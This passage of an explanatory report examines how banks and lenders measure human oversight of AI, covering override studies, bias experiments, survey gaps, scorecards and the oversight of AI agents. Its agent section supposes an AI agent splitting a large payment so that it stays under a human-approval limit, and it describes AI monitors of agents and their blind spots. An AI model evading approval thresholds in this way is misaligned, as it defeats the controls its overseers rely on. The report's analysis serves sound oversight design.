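The positive results come from information that might not appear in a credit file. One officer noted that a borrower with a pending court case was the plaintiff, which makes the case much less worrying. Another recorded that a food producer's son was willing to help pay the interest. On a CNY 100,000 loan, mentioning family support was associated with about CNY 900 more profit relative to the AI's terms.

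The negative results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues treat a borrower's other loans as a sign of complexity, and these loans were by far the most important factor in their combined analysis. But people with several loans may default more often. Since the officers usually lent more than the AI recommended, each extra default would reduce their profit relative to the AI's, even if they had understood the file perfectly. The hometown result is less open to this objection, because there is no obvious reason for borrowers who share an officer's birthplace to be riskier.

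### Changing what reviewers are paid for

The Chinese lender had been displaying each officer's progress in approving loans on a large screen, which encouraged officers to keep up with one another. From 1 July 2024, it began judging officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans approved over the previous 12 months.

After the change, family support, lawsuit explanations and long comments were associated with larger gains over the AI's terms than before. The penalties for hometown ties and late-Friday approvals were no longer statistically significant. The penalty for falling behind colleagues remained, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half. The effects of fatigue and complexity got worse, and Chen and colleagues suggest this was because officers who had to care about quality found each decision more demanding.

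This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The officers were fairly new and may have been improving anyway, and the researchers had to leave out 6,730 loans that hadn't matured, probably more of them from the second half of the year. But the results fit Berg and colleagues' finding that loan officers paid for volume altered data to get applicants past the model. The results also suggest that a firm can't improve its overrides through pay alone. If it rewards careful decisions, it may also need to give each reviewer fewer files.

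A lender might want its reviewers both to choose borrowers who will repay and to treat applicants fairly. Officers who favour people from their own town could be treating other applicants unfairly even if every loan were profitable. Neither the slider experiment nor the Chinese study tested for discrimination.

### Whether reviewers correct a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking and the rest in human resources. The team based the experiment on the behaviour of real people instead of invented loan files (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

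1. They recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". In the lending task, each received the equivalent of €4.30, which tripled in value, and could send back any amount to the lender. Applicants also did sums against the clock for the hiring task.
2. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.
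3. They asked the professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. A random third or so had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose performed.

The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The professionals who used it were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, a clearer warning than most real reviewers would get.

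The warning didn't protect applicants. The professionals favoured women somewhat when they had no AI. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI didn't remove nationality bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

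An AI can thus strongly affect who gets chosen even when its acceptance rate is low. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 pairs, each with a man and a woman, and would choose the woman 520 times without an AI. An AI then recommends the man every time, and they choose the woman 470 times. Their override rate is 47%, which would make them look very independent in a monthly report. Yet the AI has changed 50 decisions and turned a slight preference for women into one for men. To detect this, a firm has to compare outcomes for different groups of applicants, both with and without the AI.

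Professionals who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly, to about the same extent with either AI as without one. The fair AI therefore didn't restrain them, but it also didn't help them discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had feared it might.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the experiment, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the results of people and AI together instead of testing only the AI.

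The lending task differed greatly from lending at a bank. The professionals saw six facts about each applicant, couldn't ask questions and earned only a few euros. The published results also combine lending with hiring, so they could hide differences between bankers and recruiters. The experiment is good evidence that having a person involved doesn't automatically remove an AI's bias, but it can't show how often a loan officer with a full file would correct that bias.

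A later hiring experiment supports the same conclusion. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs alongside simulated AI models that preferred candidates of certain races. They concluded that biased recommendations limit human agency.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A more general objection to human oversight is that it often reassures people without protecting them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Such policies typically let a government use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person oversees the result.

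Human oversight works only if people can reliably check an algorithm's decisions, and Green concludes that the great majority of research suggests they can't. If he is right, policies requiring oversight make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person, usually a junior employee, when something goes wrong.

Green's main concern is whether people can recognise an algorithm's errors and biases. The Joint Research Centre's results support him, as does the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm, although the Dane County judge did better than the tool there. The slider experiment, in which giving people more discretion reduced late payment, doesn't contradict him, because the lenders only had to know something useful about their own customers, not check whether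 the neural network was faulty.

A bank could reasonably accept both findings. It might let a relationship manager raise a credit limit because she has visited the borrower's factory, but not count her review as protection against a discriminatory score. It would then need another safeguard, such as regular tests of the model and of final decisions.

Green's argument also applies imperfectly to lending, because the policies he examined concern government decisions in places such as courts and welfare agencies. A lender eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid, so its reviewers have a better chance to improve if someone gives them the results. The professionals in the European experiment said they lacked this feedback.

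Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. He doesn't propose letting algorithms decide alone. Public review fits governments better than private lenders. But a bank could easily adopt the written justification, with its evidence, by running a trial like the slider experiment before it tells its board or its supervisor that reviewers will catch the model's mistakes.

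### Encouraging disagreement

Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically, according to a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In some cases, disagreeing with the AI produced better results for both lender and borrower. This suggests that reviewers' ability depends partly on how a firm sets up the task, which would weaken the case for Green's pessimism.

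Encouraging reviewers to disagree with the AI can also backfire if they disagree more often without getting better at choosing when. Team A from the earlier example caught half of the AI's 400 errors and wrongly changed 1% of its 9,600 correct recommendations. If a new instruction raised the detection rate to 60% but doubled the share of correct recommendations changed, the team would fix 40 more of the AI's errors and introduce 96 more of its own. A firm that tries this should measure both effects, because the higher detection rate alone would make the instruction look successful.

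Firms sometimes want a person involved mainly so that customers will accept an automated decision. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which adding a person increased the uptake of automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. The overall effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose an AI's investment advice is right 80% of the time and half of customers follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Then 40% of customers follow good advice and 10% follow bad advice. If a human adviser lowers the accuracy to 75% but persuades 64% of customers to follow the advice, those figures rise to 48% and 16%, so more customers benefit but more are also harmed.

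*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large European savings bank that tested whether human involvement in investment advice benefits the customers who receive it. The experiment included advice produced by AI alone and advice produced by AI and a human together. A firm that tracked only whether its advisers' overrides were right would miss the effect on customers' uptake of the advice.

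### How far the results apply to newer AI

The scoring model in the slider experiment dates from 2017, and the reviewer's advantage may have shrunk since then. For companies with social media accounts, even that model performed as well as the lenders' extra judgement, which Costello and colleagues take as a sign that it was already learning from unconventional data. The Chinese lender's AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and uses language models and image recognition. Comments by the lender's officers on family support and lawsuits were still associated with better results, so even a model with that much data can lack useful facts.

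A language model could, however, read those comments. If the lender gave them to its AI before the final decision, the AI could take account of the son's promise to help with the interest, and the officer would have less reason to override it. Officers would still be valuable for obtaining the information and checking that the son meant what he said. But their contribution would show up in the AI's recommendation instead of in their overrides, and a lender that judged them by override accuracy might conclude that they had become useless.

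The findings on incentives and fatigue seem more likely to last, because they depend on people more than on the model. A better AI won't stop a loan officer from favouring someone from home, and a faster one could make fatigue worse if the firm then gives each officer more files. The results on bias may last too, since the European professionals were influenced by a fairly simple model that showed its reasons as plus and minus signs. A fluent written explanation might influence reviewers more or make errors easier to spot, probably depending on whether they can check it against the documents.

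A lender can test its reviewers after each major model update by letting them change the AI's terms on a randomly chosen group of files but not on the rest. It then compares the profit on all the files in each group, counting refused applications as zero. If the reviewers' advantage disappears after the lender adds bank-account data to the model, for example, they may have been relying on information that the model now has.

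## Why firms record who may intervene but not whether they were right

Few banks seem to test their reviewers at all, let alone after every model update. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports a 2026 study by Risk Benchmarking, a research service of the trade publication Risk.net. Only one bank in five used tools to formally monitor whether human review of its generative AI worked. Other banks relied on judgement.

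The banks with formal measures include four of the six global systemically important banks that answered (banks so large that their failure could threaten the world's financial system). These four and two challenger banks, which are newer competitors to established banks, track figures such as hit rates, escalations and error detection. If these six are all of the one in five banks with formal measures, then about 30 banks answered the question, and two thirds of the largest banks measure their reviewers, compared with about one in twelve of the rest.

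*Model Risk*, Risk.net's page on the study, lists 44 banks in total. Even if the 30 or so were a random sample, the 95% interval for "one in five" would be about 10% to 37%. The true share could also be lower, because banks that answer questions about model risk probably take it more seriously than most.

The measures may not show whether reviewers were right. A "hit rate" could mean the share of overrides that proved correct or the share of outputs that reviewers changed. A count of the errors that reviewers detected leaves out the ones they missed.

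Many banks lack the records to check whether interventions were right. In the same study, a third of banks kept no logs for their generative AI models (WatersTechnology, *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*). Roughly half kept logs but used them mainly for audits or for investigating problems. Only one, a specialist European lender, said it recorded and reviewed every prompt and output. A bank can use a log to investigate a single case, but it needs to analyse many entries together to learn how often its reviewers are wrong.

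### What the larger surveys asked

Three larger surveys reveal less about this gap because they mostly cover people's concerns or which controls exist. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) uses the survey of 230 US banking professionals mentioned earlier. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries for the software companies SAS and Microsoft. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, and Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, report the results of that survey.

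| Survey | Result closest to human oversight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 55% of financial firms named loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI | Concern |
| Wolters Kluwer | 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to AI safety | Opinion, from four options |
| FT Longitude | 18% of banks had fully operational AI governance, and 42% lacked defined kill switches | Whether controls exist |

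Wolters Kluwer didn't ask whether reviewers' overrides were right, and none of the FT Longitude figures that Noto and Gibson report covers this either. The Cambridge figure in the table doesn't show whether firms test their reviewers, since a firm may worry about losing oversight whether or not it has done so. Readers therefore can't use these results to estimate how many firms back-test overrides.

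The sponsors also have something to sell. Wolters Kluwer offers compliance services, SAS sells software for managing AI risk, and Microsoft sells AI to banks. Their figures may still be right, but the exact wording of the questions is worth checking. For example, American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates the Wolters Kluwer result. Respondents had to choose the weakest of four areas, even if their bank was well prepared in all of them. FT Longitude's 42% is probably a better guide to how many banks lack a kill switch, although it also relies on executives' reports about their own banks.

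The FT Longitude results also suggest that many banks don't have a complete record of who may intervene. Gibson reports that 26% of the banks had no dedicated policy for AI model risk, and 92% had at least one large language model developed or running outside formal governance. Banks seem to record who may intervene better than whether those people were right, but they often do both poorly.

### Why authority is easier to record

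One likely reason is that supervisors ask banks to name who is responsible. Duffus, who has worked on shutting off bank AI, told American Banker that regulators expect every bank to appoint a person who is responsible if an AI model goes wrong and who can stop or redirect it. Herbert Swaniker, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, said banks need to show "how decisions are made and who is overseeing these risks", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). A bank can meet both expectations without knowing whether any override was right.

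Access systems probably also make the names easy to collect. An administrator has to give an underwriter's account permission before she can approve loans, so the bank gets a list of people who can approve loans even if nobody is studying oversight. The bank can list correct overrides only if someone saves each AI recommendation, waits for the outcome and matches the two.

The surveys didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits what firms have told the Bank of England. After holding three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, the Bank reported that their risk teams were cautious about AI, possibly because they wanted to be able to demonstrate fully that they met supervisors' expectations. A team with that aim will probably start by collecting what supervisors ask for.

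Lack of awareness is a weaker explanation. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that by June 2026 bank leaders had begun to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of firms named loss of oversight as a risk, so they were evidently aware of it too.

### Late outcomes and small numbers

Some outcomes become known only years later, or never, which helps to explain why lenders don't test their overrides. Such delays can't explain much of the Risk Benchmarking result, which concerned generative AI. A second person can often check a model's summary of a loan file or draft reply to a customer against the documents on the same day. If slow outcomes were the main obstacle, most banks should be measuring the people who review this work, but only one in five does. Some of the others may not have had time to set up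 measures for a fairly new technology.

Having few overrides also makes it hard to measure whether reviewers were right. The lender in the earlier example needed about 470 low-side overrides to distinguish an 8% default rate from a 12% one, and a bank making 100 a year would take nearly five years to reach that number. This might explain why the largest banks, which handle more cases, measure their reviewers more often. But those banks also have more staff and face closer supervision, which could explain it too, and the two challenger banks measure their reviewers despite being smaller.

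Having few overrides is also a poor reason not to record their results. The bank with 100 overrides a year will have enough results in five years only if it starts recording them now, and it could spot a very high default rate much sooner.

Firms' difficulty with measurement extends well beyond overrides. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 55% of financial firms said it was difficult to measure the value of their AI, as did 76% of large financial institutions. A firm that struggles to measure the value of its AI will probably find it even harder to measure how much its reviewers add. Large institutions have the most cases to analyse, so a lack of cases doesn't seem to explain their difficulty.

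### Divided data and limited staff

One possible reason is that the information needed to judge an override is spread across too many departments. For a low-side override, the model team may have the score, the lending business may have the underwriter's decision, and the collections department may have the repayment record. The risk team that would check whether the override was right may have none of these.

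The evidence for this is indirect. *Model Risk* reports that most of the banks had set up committees to govern AI but that ownership was fragmented. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that some banks treat AI as a model risk for specialist teams, while others treat it as a risk to the whole enterprise that senior leaders should oversee. Neither finding shows where banks keep their data. But if nobody is clearly responsible for checking whether reviewers are right, no department has much reason to pay for combining the records.

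Model risk teams also have little time to spare. Risk.net found that they were taking on more AI work without more resources. Some looked after as few as 25 to 74 models, while one very large US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999. If a bank had human reviewers for 300 of its 3,000 models and spent two days a year testing the overrides for each of the 300, the work would occupy nearly three full-time staff. A large bank could afford this, so cost seems to explain why banks postpone the work better than it explains why none of them do it.

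### Embarrassment, lawsuits and targets

Firms may also prefer not to know whether their staff's decisions were right. If an insurer found that 60 of 200 refused claims should have been paid, the finding would embarrass the managers responsible and could help the customers' lawyers. A list of the people allowed to refuse claims carries much less risk.

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for firms not to test whether their reviewers were right, but this is conjecture. The largest banks presumably face the most lawsuits, yet they measure their reviewers more often than other banks do. A firm that avoids testing also takes a legal risk, because it may later have to show that its human review was more than a formality.

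There is slightly more evidence about targets. Wolters Kluwer argues that employers encourage automation bias when they reward speed or volume without considering the quality of decisions. In its survey, 27% of respondents chose misaligned incentives as the greatest human risk to AI safety, the second most common answer after automation bias. These are bankers' opinions, but they fit the findings of Berg and colleagues and Chen and colleagues about loan officers judged on volume.

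Such targets explain careless reviewing better than they explain a lack of measurement, but they could still discourage managers from measuring. If a team has to close 5,000 money-laundering alerts a month, investigators who recheck old alerts for mistakes have less time to close new ones, and the team could miss its target.

### What credit rating models suggest

Most of these obstacles also apply to credit rating models, where international standards and EU law require banks to track how overridden ratings perform. Defaults take a year to appear, an analyst may override only a dozen ratings, and the results can embarrass people. Even so, banks and supervisors have developed suitable tests. A lack of techniques therefore probably does not explain why firms fail to test other kinds of override.

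With rating models, banks have a duty to do the analysis and can often see the outcome, and these differences probably matter more. Because the duty and the data usually come together, the comparison can't show which of the two matters more. The four very large banks that measure human review of generative AI do so without such a specific rule, though close supervision may have encouraged them.

A legal duty also doesn't guarantee a useful test. None of these surveys measured how well banks comply with the rules on rating overrides. The nearest evidence comes from the Risk Benchmarking study, which found that many banks had no documented plan for the failure of their most important models. Banks tested models thoroughly before launch but often dealt with later breaches case by case, even at some large lenders. If banks are less careful with important models after launch, some of them probably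 treat the yearly analysis of overrides as a formality.

American regulators have withdrawn SR 11-7, which included an instruction to analyse overrides. This may provide a better test of whether banks do so because of a regulatory duty. *Model Risk* reports that most banks expect supervisors to relax their scrutiny of models in the United States and tighten it in Europe. If the duty drives the testing, American banks should be testing overrides less than similar European banks in a few years' time. If they carry on as before, they probably find the results useful.

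### Making someone responsible for the whole process

In May 2026, Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that executives at the Bank of England and an international regulatory body had called human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They said a firm should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process in which it uses the AI, as it would have done before the technology existed.

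A firm can learn more about its process by checking a random sample of outputs than by approving every one without measuring accuracy, and it can do so in less time. Suppose a bank sends customers 100,000 AI-drafted letters a month. Reading each one for two minutes would take about 3,300 hours, and reviewers who rarely found an error would probably stop reading closely. Checking a random 1,000 for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, about a twentieth of the time. If staff found 12 wrong letters in that sample, the executive responsible for the letters would know that the error rate was probably between 0.7% and 2.1%.

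However, about 1,200 customers would still receive a wrong letter. That may be acceptable if the letters are about branch opening hours, but not if they refuse people loans. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, another Risk.net article, a practitioner named Sharma calls having a human in the loop "the single most important control for mitigating risks such as hallucination" (false statements that an AI presents as fact). Sharma also says banks can't validate generative AI as exhaustively as deterministic models. A bank that relies on reviewers to make up for weaker testing of the model has even more reason to test the reviewers.

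Testing is still needed under the officials' approach, too. At the Bank of England roundtables, participants said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more testing and monitoring of the outcomes of whole AI systems, and limits on what those systems could do. An executive who answers for the whole process would need the results, including how often the final decisions are wrong.

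The officials' approach could also make the gap worse if firms respond only by naming that executive. Firms have less reason to measure harm from AI if they don't expect to be held responsible for it, and they don't yet agree with regulators on who should be. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of financial firms. The most common answer among firms was that responsibility should depend on the case.

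Under this approach, people would also intervene less often but with larger effects. An executive might require approval for an AI agent's refunds above £200 instead of £500. That is a single intervention, so it has no meaningful override rate, but it could affect thousands of customers.

The bank could test the new limit by keeping the old £500 limit for a random tenth of refund requests and comparing wrong refunds, complaints and delays under the two. With 20,000 requests a month, 2,000 would stay under the old limit, so the bank might learn more about this one decision than the invented lender learned from 150 low-side overrides. The bank couldn't test an emergency shutdown the same way, because leaving a faulty agent running for a tenth of customers would expose them to the harm the shutdown was meant to stop.

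## Combining the measures and acting on them

A firm can rarely tell from one measure what to change. The table lists five patterns a firm may find when it reads its measures together.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides, short reviews, low detection rate | Reviewers have too many cases or trust the AI too much, or their screen lacks the facts they need | Give them similar errors with more time and no AI recommendation | If they now catch the errors, send fewer cases for review. If not, add the missing facts, or retrain or reassign reviewers |
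| Few overrides, high detection rate | The AI is rarely wrong, or the seeded cases are too easy | Have experts re-examine a random sample of accepted recommendations | If they find few errors, review only a sample or remove the checkpoint. If they find many, write harder seeded cases |
| Many accurate overrides | The model lacks facts that reviewers have, or it has got worse | Read the reasons for overriding, and compare the model's accuracy now with its accuracy at launch | Add the data or repair the model, and keep the reviewers until the repair works |
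| Many inaccurate overrides | A few reviewers judge badly, or everyone follows a bad rule or incentive | Split the results by reviewer, reason and distance from the cut-off | Retrain or reassign the few, change the rule or incentive, or narrow the right to override |
| Override rate falls but the AI's error rate doesn't | Reviewers catch fewer errors, or they make fewer needless changes | Use seeded cases with right and wrong recommendations | If they catch fewer errors, cut the workload or rotate reviewers. If they make fewer needless changes, do nothing |

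A falling override rate is especially easy to misread, because reviewers may be overturning fewer correct recommendations or catching fewer errors. Team A in the earlier example made 296 overrides in 10,000 cases, correcting 200 of the AI's 400 errors and overturning 96 correct recommendations. Suppose it later makes only 200 overrides, while the AI still makes 400 errors. If the team no longer overturns any correct recommendations, it still corrects 200 errors, and the number of wrong decisions left after review falls from 296 to 200. If it still overturns 96, it corrects only 104 errors and leaves 392 wrong decisions. A test with 100 seeded errors would help distinguish the two cases, since a team as alert as before would catch about 50 and one that had grown careless would catch about 26.

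Even when overrides are accurate, a large number of them can mean that a firm is paying people to correct the same fault every day. Suppose an insurer's AI misreads one hospital's invoices, and claims handlers correct 300 of these errors a month. If they catch 80% of the errors, there are 375 a month in total, and 75 customers still get a wrong decision. Repairing the model would help those 75 customers and save the handlers' time.

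Restricting overrides can reduce losses quickly where those losses are concentrated in a small group of cases. Without the 20 low-side overrides furthest below the cut-off, the invented lender would have made a profit of $11,500 instead of a loss of $16,500. The lender could require a second signature for such cases. It would then need to watch for reviewers who edit the inputs instead, as loan officers did at the European bank that allowed no overrides.

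### When to remove a checkpoint

Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers correct 16 of those errors but wrongly override 10 correct recommendations, so the review prevents a net 6 wrong decisions. At six minutes a case, it takes 1,000 hours, or about 167 hours for each wrong decision avoided. This is a poor use of reviewers' time if the errors are £50 fees, but perhaps a good one if an error could be a £2 million payment to the wrong company.

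A firm may have other reasons to keep a checkpoint where people rarely intervene. The vendor's technology officer says in The Business Times that a bank may need one for audit or accountability, but should be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls. If an EU lender stopped reviewing loan refusals, they could also become solely automated decisions under data protection law.

A short trial would hardly help the firm decide whether to remove the checkpoint. If a random tenth of the cases skipped review, the firm would expect about 2 wrong decisions among those 1,000 cases, compared with 1.4 if people had reviewed them, and a difference that small could easily be chance. It would do better to base the decision on seeded cases and second reviews. Before removing the checkpoint, it should write down the error rate at which it would bring the reviewers back, and afterwards it should keep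 checking a random sample.

### Setting limits before the results arrive

Managers who set a limit after seeing a bad figure can usually choose one that the figure doesn't breach. American banks now have more freedom to choose their limits, since the April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, omits overrides. MathWorks' *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026) argues that dropping a practice from the guidance doesn't mean supervisors consider it unnecessary. MathWorks, which sells modelling software, recommends that banks decide deliberately which older practices, such as override monitoring, to keep.

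For an override rate, a firm can base the limits on ordinary monthly variation:

Limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the expected rate and n is the number of cases. For the invented lender, which expects to approve 5% of the 3,000 applicants below the cut-off, the limits are 3.8% and 6.2%. Using 1.96 instead of 3 would give narrower limits, but a lender that checked them every month would get at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. With 3, that would happen in about one year in thirty.

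Limits of this kind can detect a change, but a team that has always been careless will stay within them. The minimum detection rate should therefore depend on how much harm the firm will accept. Suppose an AI makes 400 errors a month, reviewers wrongly override 50 correct recommendations, and the board accepts no more than 250 wrong decisions after review. The reviewers must then correct at least 200 of the AI's errors, which is a detection rate of 50%.

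The firm also has to decide how to treat uncertain results. With 100 seeded errors, it could count 40 or fewer catches as a breach and 60 or more as a pass, because the 95% interval then lies entirely on one side of 50%. For anything in between, it would run more cases.

A breach should lead to an investigation rather than a fixed remedy. MathWorks gives an example in which a model for predicting borrower defaults breached its limit on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and actual defaults across groups of borrowers. Under the bank's rule, experts had to review the result. The model had generally predicted more defaults than occurred, so it was too cautious, and the breach alone didn't justify rebuilding it.

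An investigation may take weeks, so the firm should agree beforehand on temporary protections, such as a second reviewer for large loans. The *Template* for an escalation decision matrix, published on GitHub for financial firms, gives each trigger an automatic action, a responsible role, a deadline and a list of evidence to keep. For example, if an AI agent attempts a prohibited action, the system blocks it and alerts compliance and security staff, who have 15 minutes to respond. The template's deadlines are only suggestions, but a firm that sets a deadline can see who missed it.

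An independent risk team, rather than the people responsible for fixing the problem, should declare a breach and decide when it is over. At a lender, the head of loan operations can reduce caseloads or reassign reviewers, and the model's owner can repair the model. But the head of operations may be judged on how many loans their own team processes, so they should not decide whether there is a breach. The risk team should also approve any change to a limit and keep the old limit on the report for a few months. If nobody acts by the deadline, the matter should go to an executive who can suspend the AI.

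### Scorecards for loans and fraud alerts

A scorecard needs few enough measures that someone will read them all. This one would suit the invented lender:

| Loan approval | Denominator | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Low-side override rate | Reviewed applications below the cut-off | Monthly |
| High-side override rate | Reviewed applications at or above the cut-off | Monthly |
| Decisions faster than the minimum review time | All reviewed applications | Monthly |
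| Detection rate | Seeded cases with a wrong recommendation | Quarterly |
| Default rate on low-side overrides, beside the break-even rate | Low-side overrides made at least 12 months ago | Quarterly |
| Default rate on declined applicants approved at random | Those loans, once 12 months old | Yearly |

The lender should also compare override rates across groups of applicants with similar scores. The two default rates will always describe last year's reviewers and perhaps last year's model, so the lender needs the seeded cases for a more current view.

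A bank's fraud queue produces results sooner. In this example, software blocks suspicious card payments and analysts decide whether to release them.

| Fraud-alert queue | Denominator | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Payments released by analysts | Blocked payments reviewed | Weekly |
| Fraud on released payments | Payments released at least 60 days ago | Monthly |
| Genuine payments that stayed blocked | Random sample of upheld blocks, checked with customers | Monthly |
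| Fraud that raised no alert | All confirmed fraud | Monthly |
| Alerts opened after the reversal window closed | Alerts on payments that went through but could still be recalled | Weekly |
| Detection rate | Seeded alerts with a wrong recommendation | Quarterly |

Suppose analysts review 1,000 blocked payments, release 600 and later learn that 6 of those were fraudulent. Of the 400 they keep blocked, 40 are genuine. The next month, with the same mix of payments, they release only 400, of which 2 are fraudulent. The fraud rate on released payments has halved from 1% to 0.5%, but 236 genuine payments now stay blocked. The analysts have stopped 4 more frauds and blocked 196 more genuine payments. The bank would notice the extra blocked payments only if it checked the ones its analysts chose not to release.

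### How targets distort the measures

Reviewers can meet most targets without reviewing any better. Suppose a bank tries to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring staff to override 5% of the AI's recommendations, when only 1% are wrong. In 10,000 cases, staff must make 500 overrides but the AI makes only 100 errors, so at least 400 of the overrides will reject correct recommendations. A strict limit on overrides can leave errors uncorrected, because a team close to its limit near the end of the month may let obvious ones through.

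Speed targets do the most harm to the review of the hardest cases. Suppose an analyst gets 20 simple alerts a day that take 4 minutes each and 5 complicated ones that take 40 minutes each, for a total of 280 minutes. If the bank sets a target average of 5 minutes, the analyst has 125 minutes for all 25 alerts. The simple ones still need 80 minutes, which leaves 9 minutes for each complicated one. The analyst would meet the target but would be more likely to miss the most elaborate money laundering schemes.

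McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* describes a similar problem with customer-service bots. A bot might handle 90% of payment disputes without passing them to a person, but the total cost can rise if customers call back three days later because it didn't resolve them. A bank that rewarded its staff for reducing escalations could have the same problem if they raised the threshold for referring cases to a person.

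A target for the detection rate can also mislead if reviewers learn to recognise seeded cases. A firm that wants to reward good reviewing could have independent experts judge a random sample of each team's decisions, including those where the team agreed with the AI. Teams would then gain little from overriding more or less often for its own sake, though they might learn to copy the experts' mistakes.

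### Overseeing AI agents

A person can't follow everything an AI agent does. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026). If each of 200 steps independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one wrong step. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a lesson from the FCA's live testing programme that testing before launch can't cover every route an agent might take either. It adds that falling back on human control is a limited way to verify everything an agent might do.

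One option is to check a sample of decisions, taking a larger share where the risk is higher. Suppose an agent makes 95,000 payments a month to known recipients and 5,000 to new ones. Staff check 500 from each group and find 1 wrong payment to a known recipient and 15 to new ones. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives an estimated 190 + 150 = 340 wrong payments, or 0.34%. Dividing the 16 errors by the 1,000 checks would give 1.6%, nearly five times too high, because staff checked a larger share of the risky payments. The estimate for known recipients is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 33 to 1,070 wrong payments. A bank that checked only payments to new recipients could miss most of the errors.

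A firm can also require human approval above a certain value, one of the risk-based triggers that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance calls for, according to CNA. But an agent could get past a £5,000 limit by splitting a £12,000 payment into three, even if it was only trying to finish the job without waiting. The limit should apply to the total paid to each recipient over a day or a week.

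Some errors appear only when a reviewer looks at the whole sequence of actions. An agent might update a supplier's bank details after receiving an e-mail, match an invoice to an order and then pay £4,800. Each action could be within the agent's authority, but together they could mean that a fraudster has redirected the money. Reviewers should therefore sample complete tasks, from the original instruction to the final payment.

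Another AI can monitor far more of these sequences than people can read, and alert staff to suspicious ones. Staff then need to audit the monitor by giving it sequences with known errors and by reading a random sample of those it passed. If they check only its alerts, they'll learn how often it raises false alarms but not what it misses. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also overlook the same problems.

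People can have more influence by reviewing the rules an agent writes than by reviewing individual payments. The Asian Banker describes a large bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, which an analytics team must approve before they take effect. The system has helped to develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% year on year. That fall doesn't show how much the reviewers contributed, since the agent's proposals may have been good to begin with. The bank could find out by running the rejected rules on live payments, without blocking any, to see whether they would have caught fraud or mostly stopped genuine customers.

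Measurements of an agent's error rate and its reviewers' detection rate can quickly go out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), firms often need to adjust working agents every couple of days. At that rate, a quarterly test could average over dozens of versions of an agent, so a firm should repeat at least a short test after each significant change.

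### What oversight costs

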